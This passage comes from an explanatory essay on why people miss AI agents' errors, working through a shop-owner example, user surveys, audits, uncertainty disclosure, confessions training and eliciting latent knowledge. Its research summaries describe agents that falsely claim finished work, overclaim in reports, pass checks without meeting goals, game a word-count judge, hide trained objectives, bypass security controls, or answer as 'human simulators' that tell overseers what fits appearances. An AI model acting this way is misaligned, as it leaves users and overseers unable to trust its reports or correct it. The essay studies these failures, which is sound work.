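An auditor must be able to judge which other options were available, including any the assistant left out, and which of them the owner would have chosen if well informed. Averaging removes the accountant's random errors but not an error he shares with the assistant. If he, like the assistant, assumes that the owner chooses bowls by price, he will conclude that switching to the wholesaler saved her money on every order of bowls he checks.

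An AI auditor could check every order, but it might make the same assumption. Even comparing two documents is difficult for AI judges. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how similar edited documents were in meaning to the originals. In the harder cases, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs. AI judges also tended to overrate damaged documents that looked intact.

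The owner could instead judge the sampled orders herself, before seeing what the assistant chose. She might get through 32 orders in a few days, but somebody else would have to find the suppliers the assistant left out and think to mention the potter.

### The argument for a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that all of humanity could lose control through an accumulation of ordinary decisions, even if no AI systems coordinate to seize power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because economies and states depend on people's work and so can't neglect their basic needs for long. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of income.

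Both forms of influence would weaken if AI did most of the work and made most of the decisions. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to competitors that didn't. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Each loss would also make the others worse, since companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

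Kulveit and colleagues think economic growth could hide this change, because people might become richer while their share of economic influence shrank. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Sharma and colleagues, who studied real conversations with a chatbot, suggest the process might begin with people who work with AI outcompeting those who work without it, even if the values expressed in the joint work differ systematically from those of people working alone.

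The parallel with the shop owner is only partial. She raises no objection because she doesn't know what she has lost, but a society might know and still fail to act, since anyone who held back alone would fall behind.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the most convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and other assets, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to coordinate. The essay adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, and that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges.

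Defenders of the argument reply that AI systems may serve institutions rather than the people nominally in charge. They point to Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the name of a king who has little say in how the government spends it. One critic answered that people noticed British kings losing their power, since it took a civil war and several revolutions. Defenders also argue that consumers are a weak check on culture because culture shapes what they want.

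It is reasonable to hope that people will respond in time to a change as obvious as leaders losing control of their governments. That hope is less reasonable for a slow change in what people value, because people whose values have changed may not see the change as a problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself describes a scenario in which people come to prefer AI systems that play down such risks, and dismiss warnings from other systems.

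Corrigibility might help, depending on what the word means. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argued that corrigibility would solve this kind of problem, but said they didn't mean corrigibility in Christiano's sense.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Their feedback loops all make the problem worse, whereas in the past people have often resisted new technologies or changed how societies used them. Jedlička also observes that people respond to what they believe is happening, true or not. Customers who think a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. People might therefore resist AI before it harms them. This objection is strong for losses that are easy to imagine, such as losing a job,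 but weaker for losses like the shop owner's, because people who believe that AI serves them well have no reason to resist it.

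## What users report about agents' errors

Users can report an agent's error only if they noticed it or learned of it later, and this limits all evidence from users. If a researcher asked the shop owner what her assistant had got wrong, she might mention a late order or a box of the wrong bowls. She would mention the frying pans only after the coating peeled, and the potter only if somebody had told her about him.

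### Complaints on Reddit

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI tools. They counted a failure when an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect or want. This definition includes the cases that cause delegation regret, as well as agents that ignore a plan or misreport their work, but excludes complaints that the AI wasn't capable enough. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described at least one failure and sorted the failures into 23 categories.

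Those posts make up 2.7% of the total, but this is not a failure rate, since many posts were not about a particular task. In a comparison with human readers, the model found 66% of failures, averaged across categories. It had already flagged most of the posts in that comparison, so it may have missed a larger share of failures elsewhere.

The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4% of 6,623 reported failures). The next most common were that it broke an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected procedure (11.5%) or claimed to have done something it had not (10.3%). A user can recognise all of these by comparing the agent's behaviour with something she already has, such as a clock, her own instruction or the file the agent claims to have changed.

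When an agent makes a value-inference error, the user often has nothing to compare its work with. The closest category is probably planning failure, which includes agents that reinterpret the goal and accounts for only 1.8% of the reports. No category covers an agent that does acceptable work but never shows its user a better option. Some complaints about wasted resources come close, but noticing the waste can take expertise. One user objected that an agent had called a language model separately for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have worked. A user who couldn't program probably wouldn't have noticed.

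Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of the reports, while complaints about wasted time and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and users gave them larger tasks. That is plausible, but the share would also fall if agents broke instructions in ways that were harder to spot.

### What people remember

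In July and August 2026 the researchers surveyed 73 people, most of whom used agents daily. They first asked each person to describe a time when an agent had not worked as expected. Only 36 described a specific failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read descriptions and example stories for five categories and said whether they had experienced them. With these prompts, at least one person reported experiencing each category.

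The gap was largest for over-positivity, or answering criticism with flattery or excessive apology. Of the 16 people asked about it, 13 (81%) had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Spearman's rho measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Across categories, it was −0.06 between unprompted recall and prompted experience, and 0.03 between Reddit counts and prompted experience, so neither unprompted recall nor Reddit was a useful guide to which failures most people had experienced.

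Mittal and colleagues attribute the gap in recall to memory, but their question may have contributed. They asked about one occasion, so 36 accounts could not have shown everything people remembered. They also asked whether anything had gone wrong, and many people may not think of flattery as something going wrong.

Prompting helps people remember failures they noticed, but not failures they missed. Only 4 of 17 people reported experiencing "deceptive optimization", in which an agent passes a check without achieving what the user wanted. It may have happened only to those four, or it may have happened to all 17 and only four noticed. In general, more people reported experiencing the categories that participants rated as easier to notice (rho = 0.46). This could mean that visible failures are more common, or that people don't know about many of the others.

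### Are serious failures harder to notice?

Participants also rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. They generally rated the more serious categories as harder to notice (rho = −0.61). Examples of such failures include bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking.

This is a correlation between perceptions. If it also held for actual damage, it would be a problem for the correction loop, because the most harmful errors would also last longest, but nobody measured how much damage the failures did or how many users caught them. In 178 of the 365 ratings, the participant had never experienced the failure and had to imagine it. Someone who finds a story alarming may also assume that the failure would be hard to catch. Participants who had experienced a failure could judge only the occasions when they noticed it.

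Differences in experience could also produce some of the correlation. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. If 80% of raters had experienced one failure and 20% had experienced another, otherwise identical one, the less familiar failure would score about 0.36 points higher for seriousness and 0.29 points lower for noticeability. This can't be the whole explanation, because average seriousness ranged from 1.83 to 4.24 across categories. Researchers could test the link directly by planting failures of known severity in people's work and counting how many they catch, as laboratory studies have done with defects in code.

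### How people check, and why they stop

The most common long-term change after a failure was to give the agent different instructions (36% of the measures people described), but a new instruction prevents only the kind of error that prompted it. After an agent had misreported its work, people more often proposed checking the work themselves. One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the fix by hand and began reviewing every change instead of trusting the agent's summary.

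*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers to an open question about checking, three quarters said they check the output at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never do.

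A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, often through a search engine. People checked because an earlier error had made them wary, or because they would have to answer for a mistake at work. Others didn't check because the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking would take the time they were trying to save. One person checked at first but came to trust AI more after using it for a long time. If many people do the same, they will catch a smaller share of errors as AI becomes more reliable.

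About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when the only errors in the output are hard to spot. If improvements to an agent removed the odd-looking errors first, these users would have no reason to check for the rest.

These self-reported habits don't show whether the checks found anything. In the laboratory, programmers usually checked but still left most silent defects in place. A search engine also can't show whether the AI understood what someone wanted. But some respondents said they check for relevance because the AI had misinterpreted their requests, which is closer to looking for a value-inference error.

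### Carrying on after a serious error

Noticing an error doesn't always make people more cautious. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is based on video diaries and long interviews from 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, collected between April and July 2025. Many of them kept using chatbots after serious errors because they felt that AI had made them more capable overall.

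Rhonda, a business owner (the names are pseudonyms), asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt AI had helped her leave a religious cult and brought her from 60% to over 80% of her potential, which mattered more to her than one failure. Sal, a medical student, got investment advice based on an invented figure and didn't realise this until late in the conversation. He laughed it off, saying the chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable".

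Carrying on may well be sensible, since a person who gains a great deal from AI can tolerate some errors, and Rhonda knew exactly what she had lost through hers. But people can weigh only the errors they know about. If the shop owner compares her time saved with the late orders she remembers, she leaves out the potter and the cooperative and so overrates the assistant.

The study can't show how common this attitude is, because Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up on AI after a bad error. Their interviews suggest that errors may also go unreported because people blame themselves. Lila, who doubted her own abilities, kept revising a work email with a chatbot and then berated herself for wasting time. Someone who reacts this way notices that something went wrong but may not attribute it to the AI.

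### Incidents discovered late

Public databases of AI incidents include some errors that users missed and other people found. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two such databases. In 152 of the incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.

The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found these after the report was published. In another case, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a security check that blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted those it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went online with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Both cases show how far an unnoticed error can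 spread, though they are failures of skill rather than misreadings of what someone wanted.

The counts can mislead because this category contains only errors that somebody eventually discovered. Undetected failures make up 25% of the incidents where a person was involved at each step (114 of 453) but only 16% of those where the agent worked more independently (38 of 242). A deleted database attracts more attention than a subtle misreading, which is a likelier explanation for the difference than errors being easier to notice when agents act alone. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about frequency from their counts and acknowledge that failures nobody noticed rarely appear.

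Users can report only the value-inference errors they notice, as one incident illustrates. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. He noticed the mistake because the agent had charged his card. If it had only listed some shops and left out the one he would have preferred, he would not have known there was an error to report.

One well-documented case like this is enough to show that a kind of error exists. But researchers can estimate how many errors users miss only by examining work that nobody complained about.

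### Estimating what reports leave out

Wang and colleagues checked their own search in a similar way. They took a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 database entries that their search had passed over, and found 23 that belonged in the study. That suggests they missed about 228 in total (23/280 × 2,775). An audit could apply the same method to work that users have accepted:

1. Record what an AI does for a group of users, and draw a random sample of the work they accepted without complaint.
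2. Give several independent experts the full record, including the options the AI rejected.
3. Plant some known errors to measure how many the experts miss, and include work known to be correct to measure false alarms.
4. Show each user the AI's choice and the expert's alternative without saying which is which, explain the consequences of both, and ask which she would have wanted.

The last step keeps the expert from deciding for the user what she wants.

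*To Err Is Human* (2025) shows how planted mistakes can help estimate how many real ones a checker missed. An AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly selected papers about AI, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes planted to test it. If it found the same share of the real mistakes, the papers contained about 438 (263/0.6), and it missed about 175.

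When reviewers also raise false alarms, the correction becomes

share actually wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In a study by Dong and colleagues, teaching experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct scores. If reviewers like these flagged 14% of 300 accepted decisions, the estimated error rate would be about 12% (0.14 − 0.10, divided by 0.44 − 0.10), but the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 23%. Reviewers who caught 90% of errors and objected to 2% of correct decisions would narrow that range to 8% to 16%.

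The detection rate follows from this estimate. Suppose the shop owner rightly objected to 30 of 1,000 decisions and accepted the other 970. If 12% of the accepted decisions were wrong, she missed about 116 errors and noticed about 20% of all errors.

Several AI reviewers together catch more errors than one. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. He did not measure false alarms, which would also increase with more systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where he had deleted information from a paper.

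Reviewers are more likely to find omissions if they know what should have been included. *One note in three* (2026) describes audits of AI scribes, which write up doctors' conversations with patients. In one audit, doctors in training read scripted conversations to two products, and omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. By contrast, a trial covering 48,349 visits with AI scribes got its information about errors from a survey.

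Expert audits are expensive, so they tend to be small. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts reviewed 40 cases in which an AI agent should have held back because its evidence was invalid. They estimated that the agents' reports relied on the invalid evidence 47% of the time (interval 31% to 61%). AI judges would have been cheaper, but the three tested agreed only moderately with the experts.

Experts may also share the AI's blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an AI trained on systematically flawed human judgements will make errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. Planted errors may not expose this problem, because somebody has to think of an error to plant it. If the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, the audit will overestimate the reviewers' catch rate and underestimate how many errors users miss.

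## Tests of whether disclosed uncertainty closes the gap

An audit finds errors after they happen, but the shop owner's assistant could raise some of them beforehand, because it knows better than an accountant which decisions it is unsure about. If it isn't certain that she buys bowls purely on price, it can ask her before it leaves the potter. An honest assistant that always did this would ask her about possible errors, so she would no longer have to notice them herself.

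For a question to prevent an error, five conditions have to hold:

1. The assistant is unsure about the decisions it would get wrong.
2. It says so.
3. The owner understands what the question is about.
4. She has time to answer it.
5. She knows enough to answer it correctly.

### What a hundred questions can fix

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 decisions, and 50 of them would be wrong. It asks the owner about 100 of them, including 30 of the 50, and the owner resolves 60% of those 30.

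errors left = errors × (1 − share flagged × share resolved) = 50 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 32

She fixes 18 errors. Of the 32 that remain, she missed 12 that the assistant had asked her about, and it never asked about the other 20. The assistant did well to find 30, since 100 decisions picked at random would have included about five errors.

The assistant could catch more errors by asking whenever it has even a slight doubt. The table uses invented figures to show what happens if the owner has five hours in total to answer questions, however many the assistant asks.

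| Questions | Time for each | Errors among them | Share she resolves | Errors fixed | Errors left | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 minutes | 10 | 80% | 8 | 42 | 40 |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 30 | 60% | 18 | 32 | 20 |
| 300 | 1 minute | 40 | 30% | 12 | 38 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 18 seconds | 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 | 0 |

With 300 questions instead of 100, ten more errors reach her, but she fixes six fewer. If the assistant asks about everything, it hides nothing from her, but she is little better off than at the start.

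### Whether models doubt the right decisions

The evidence on the first condition is discouraging, though most of it concerns skill rather than values. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance that a coding agent built on the same model had completed a task. After reviewing the finished work on 100 tasks, the models gave average estimates of 61% to 77%, while the true success rates were 22% to 35%.

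Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to correct, because a developer can lower all the estimates or raise the confidence level below which the assistant asks. For one model, a simple statistical rescaling removed nearly all of the mismatch. For flagging, it matters more whether the model gives lower estimates to the work that failed. The score for this is how often a model gives a higher estimate to a task the agent completed than to one it failed, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The three models scored 0.51 to 0.58 after reviewing the work and 0.53 to 0.64 when they saw only the task. The scores after review may be lower because plausible-looking solutions made the models more confident, but the differences could be due to chance.

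If the assistant's estimates for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, the shop example requires a score of about 0.89 for 100 questions to include 30 of the 50 errors. At 0.64, they would include about ten. Newer models have since replaced these three and may do better.

Instructions to look for bugs helped somewhat. With them, models rated 45% of failures as at least 70% likely to be successes, down from 72%.

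*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) comes closer to matters of judgement. An AI supervisor predicted how often an analysis would give a more positive answer if repeated with slightly different but reasonable choices. The correlation between its predictions and the actual frequencies was only 0.34 when the data contained a real effect, and 0.18 when there was none.

### Doubts about a particular person's preferences

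*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines uncertainty about what a user wants. In one example, a user says she likes savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, which makes her preference uncertain, and eventually says she has come to enjoy something sweet. When a preference was uncertain, people who read such conversations wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer alternatives 82% of the time, and to act on the old preference only 8.5% of the time.

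Eight language models then took the same kind of test in two ways. When they chose among four replies, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one for an uncertain preference 82% of the time. But when they wrote their own replies, only 37% were suitable, and 59% mainly acted on the old preference. The best model, GPT-5.4, wrote suitable replies 62% of the time.

The models could ask well enough, following the right approach on 95% of turns when the researchers told them which one to use, but they failed to choose it themselves. In four smaller models, Dey and colleagues could tell from internal activity whether a preference was settled, uncertain or revised with about 80% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Strengthening or removing this signal hardly changed the replies, so the models seemed to represent the uncertainty without using it.

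Prompts worked poorly because they also tended to make models hedge about settled preferences. Training worked better. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, rewarding the four models for connecting their internal doubt to their choice of reply raised the share of suitable replies from 55.5% to 65.5%.

AI models wrote the conversations and judged the replies, though human annotators agreed with them fairly well. A more important limit is that every uncertain case contained a cue, such as the bakeries. The shop owner never mentioned the potter, so even a model that made full use of its uncertainty might not have been uncertain about him.

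### When agents ask, and what they ask about

Current agents seldom ask users about requirements they left unstated. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-use agents on requests from simulated users who omit some requirements. On information-finding tasks, where users omitted the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

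The models asked 609 questions in total, and only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been useful, because agents often asked for confirmation when a user had requested a chance to review, but they couldn't uncover what the user had left out. The benchmark doesn't clearly show how much asking helped, partly because the simulated users often invented details in their answers and sometimes contradicted the task.

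Agents can also succeed without asking, which hides the risk they took. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 runs in which an agent got the right item despite an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two plausible items remained, and it had received a clarifying answer in only three. Asking might have wasted the user's time in these runs. But a user who gets the right item can't tell that the agent guessed, so she has no reason to watch it more closely next time.

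The wording of a question also matters. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user wants one figure from a financial table that covers 2018 and 2019. One agent asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the agent answers 131,028. Another asks which period the user means, is told 2019, and gives the correct figure, 73,260. An agent that asks only for more context meets the second condition but fails the third.

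Training can make agents ask more often and judge better when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed for 84% of all instructions. Other agents asked roughly as often but were worse at judging when to ask, so a developer who measures only how often an agent asks could reward needless questions.

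### How people respond to questions and warnings

When an AI assistant asks a user questions, its answer can improve, but the user can also become less careful in reading it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock. An AI assistant either proposed a plan at once or first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans each person received violated a stated requirement. For example, a participant might say that she would rather install the lock herself, and the plan would respect this but have the lock arrive in two weeks when she needed it within one.

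| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Part of this is harmless, because plans based on people's answers suited them better and gave them fewer reasons to ask for changes. But among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a flawed plan when a question had covered the flawed part, compared with 43% when none had. They also described the flaw less often when it was in a covered part (23% against 37%), which suggests that they looked at those parts less critically and didn't merely like them more. They didn't trust the assistant more in general than people who had received no questions.

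This effect could cancel the benefit of asking. Suppose the shop owner would catch 40% of the assistant's 50 errors by herself, leaving 30. With the 100 questions, she fixes 18 of the 30 flagged errors. If she keeps checking the other decisions as carefully as before, she also catches eight of the 20 unflagged errors, and 24 errors remain in total. If she concludes from the questions that the assistant will raise anything important and stops checking, 32 remain, slightly more than with no questions.

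Displaying the AI's confidence has similar problems. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw a shade of red behind each uncertain word. Compared with people who saw no uncertainty information, those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often, and those who saw scores for each step checked outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved participants' accuracy.

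Better uncertainty scores might have helped, because current methods often show too little uncertainty about wrong answers and the researchers did not choose answers for the quality of their scores. But people may also follow a confident tone too readily. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether its advice was correct.

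*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people struggled with the same cases that the AI was unsure about, so knowing of its doubts didn't improve their decisions. This is a good reason to expect little from disclosing uncertainty about medicine or tax law, but a weaker one when the uncertainty is about the principal's own wishes, which she usually knows better than the AI does. None of these experiments directly tested uncertainty about the principal's wishes. Even the plan that followed the questions about locks had a flaw unrelated to what the participant had just said.

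### Whether agents admit errors they have made

An assistant that didn't ask beforehand can still tell its principal afterwards. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this with errors that AI agents had made during ordinary simulated tasks. In a customer-service task, for example, an agent might enable roaming on the wrong phone line, and the system would return a success message. The researchers saved the situation just after each error and had 12 models continue from there. A model received either no help, a notice that something had gone wrong, the location of the error, or a plan for repairing it.

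Without a repair plan, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs. No other model did so in more than 6%, even when it had information that an error had occurred or where it was. The researchers used an AI judge to decide what counted as telling the customer and did not check that measure against human readers, but the gap between 74% and 6% is too large for a few misjudged messages to explain. Most models were also continuing another model's work, and might treat their own mistakes differently.

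When GPT-6.1-sol knew only where the error was, it fully recovered from 11 errors, and in nine of these it fixed the problem before telling the customer. With a plan to explain the error and ask the customer first, it fully recovered from 13 and asked every time. Full recoveries took a median of 15 steps with the plan and 11 without it.

Dokme and colleagues accept either order because the repair restores the customer's own settings, which is sensible for a phone line. But if the shop assistant comes to suspect that the owner would have preferred to keep the potter, moving the orders back without asking would be another guess about what she wants. It would also raise her costs if the first guess had been right.

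Final reports are often incomplete as well. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those runs, depending on the model, the final report omitted the gap or claimed a complete review. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that two Claude models mentioned shortcomings in 68% and 52% of the coding steps they failed, while other models did so in at most 37%. In many of the failures, the agent had seen evidence of the defect and explained it away. Pressure can make reports less accurate. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports that models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses after a failure, but almost never when the request was neutral.

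A more capable agent can admit failure less often than a weaker one. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. The weaker agent solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger agent solved 290 and never declared failure, even on the 71 tasks it got wrong. It still made fewer false claims of success (64 against 118), and a user would be better off with it overall. The agents use models from different developers, so the difference in how often they declared failure may have nothing to do with capability.

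### Confessions

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to train models to admit their failings. After finishing a task, the model writes a second text, the confession, which lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether the answer achieved each objective, and mentions any uncertainties or judgement calls. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward it earned for the task even if it confesses to cheating.

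In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with an exact number of words, and the AI judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues think honesty was the easiest way to earn the reward. Checking a specific admission takes less skill than finding the fault, so even a poor judge could confirm a wrong word count once the model had pointed it out.

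That argument holds for admissions but not for a confession that reports no problems, which the judge can check only by examining the whole task.

Barak and colleagues found that a model was less likely to confess properly when it had failed through confusion than when it had failed on purpose. They add that a model might answer honestly about everything people ask and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In its confession, the shop assistant would list "keep the costs down" as an objective and truthfully report that it had complied. It would mention the potter only if it thought leaving him had been a judgement call.

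Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used simpler training. They trained models to admit false answers to school-level factual questions, then gave the models a hidden objective and questioned them about it. Questioning scored 0.98 at detecting the hidden objectives, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. It scored 0 on models without this training, which lied. Training models to admit small errors therefore also led them to admit much more serious things. However, a sincere assistant that has misread its principal has no hidden objective to admit.

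### When the principal cannot assess what the AI knows

Suppose the assistant does suspect that the tax relief could lead to an audit. It can tell the owner about the foreign distributor, the wording of the relief and how the tax authority has treated similar claims. If she understood this, she would turn the relief down, but she can't follow it and asks, "Would I regret this?" She has to rely on the answer, and can't tell whether it reflects what the assistant knows or what she would find convincing.

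Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named the general problem of getting a model to report the information it has about events that people cannot see. The standard example, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* retells, concerns a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show, but the owner wants to know whether the diamond will be there. If a thief is going to take the diamond and tamper with the cameras, the AI may predict the tampering and still forecast a picture of a diamond.

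An obvious approach is to train the AI to answer questions, using cases where people know the truth. The AI could learn to be either a "direct translator" or a "human simulator", terms that *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also uses. A direct translator reports what the AI's own model of the world contains, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the pictures. Both give the same answer in every case that people can judge correctly, so training on those cases doesn't favour the translator. If the thief has tampered with the cameras, the translator reports the theft but the simulator says the diamond is safe. If people were fooled in some of the training cases, the simulator would score higher.

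An assistant can become a human simulator without malice, by learning that a good answer is one its principal would agree with, which is easy to confuse with one that helps her. Assuming that the assistant is honest therefore means assuming something developers don't yet know how to guarantee for questions they can't check.

Attempts to rule out the simulator have run into counterexamples. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward answers that vary more. A simulator could defeat this by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the pictures. Its answers would vary but still reveal nothing about the diamond. The center later began looking for predictions that the AI reaches in an unusual way, which might expose tampering without requiring a truthful answer.

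Recent work has made progress on narrower versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. Several techniques helped an auditor guess the secret, and the most effective involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and having the model continue it. The researchers could tell which techniques worked because they knew the secrets, but nobody could check the answer this way if the fact were beyond human expertise. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under overseers of varying quality, then asking it to act as though an ideal one were watching. This depends on the model generalizing correctly to an overseer better than any it was trained under.

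The general problem of eliciting latent knowledge remains open. In 2026 Anthropic still listed it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents it as impossible. However, an impossibility result depends on its assumptions and does not necessarily rule out methods that usually work.

### Known, suspected and unsuspected errors

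How far disclosure can help depends on what the assistant believes about its own error.

| The assistant's belief | Example | What could bring the error to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| It knows it was wrong | Returned pans show that customers mind the peeling coating, and so does she | An honest report |
| It suspects it may be wrong | It is unsure whether she would accept the risk of an audit | A question before it files the return |
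| It is confident that it is right | It assumes she would want the cheaper bowls | Facts it reports whether or not it has doubts, or a check by somebody else |

The results on confessions suggest that better training could get an assistant to disclose many more of the errors it knows about. The assistant can also raise errors it suspects by asking the owner questions, but only as many as the owner has the attention to answer. Asking at a lower level of doubt doesn't reveal wrong inferences that the assistant is sure are right, unless it asks about everything.

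Successful questions also leave behind a larger share of errors that the assistant does not seriously doubt. At the start, these were 20 of its 50 errors, or 40%. After the owner has fixed 18 of the others, they make up 63% of the remainder. If the assistant faced the same decisions again and repeated its questions about the ones she had not settled, its 82 questions would cover only 12 errors. She might reasonably conclude that it now asks too many questions and tell it to stop.

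To expose errors it doesn't suspect, the assistant would have to disclose some facts whether or not it has doubts. For instance, it could include with every proposed change a line naming whoever would lose the most. That line would have named the potter even though the assistant was sure of its choice, and the owner could have responded without any expertise. It would not have helped with the express delivery, where the owner herself lost the most, $20 each time.
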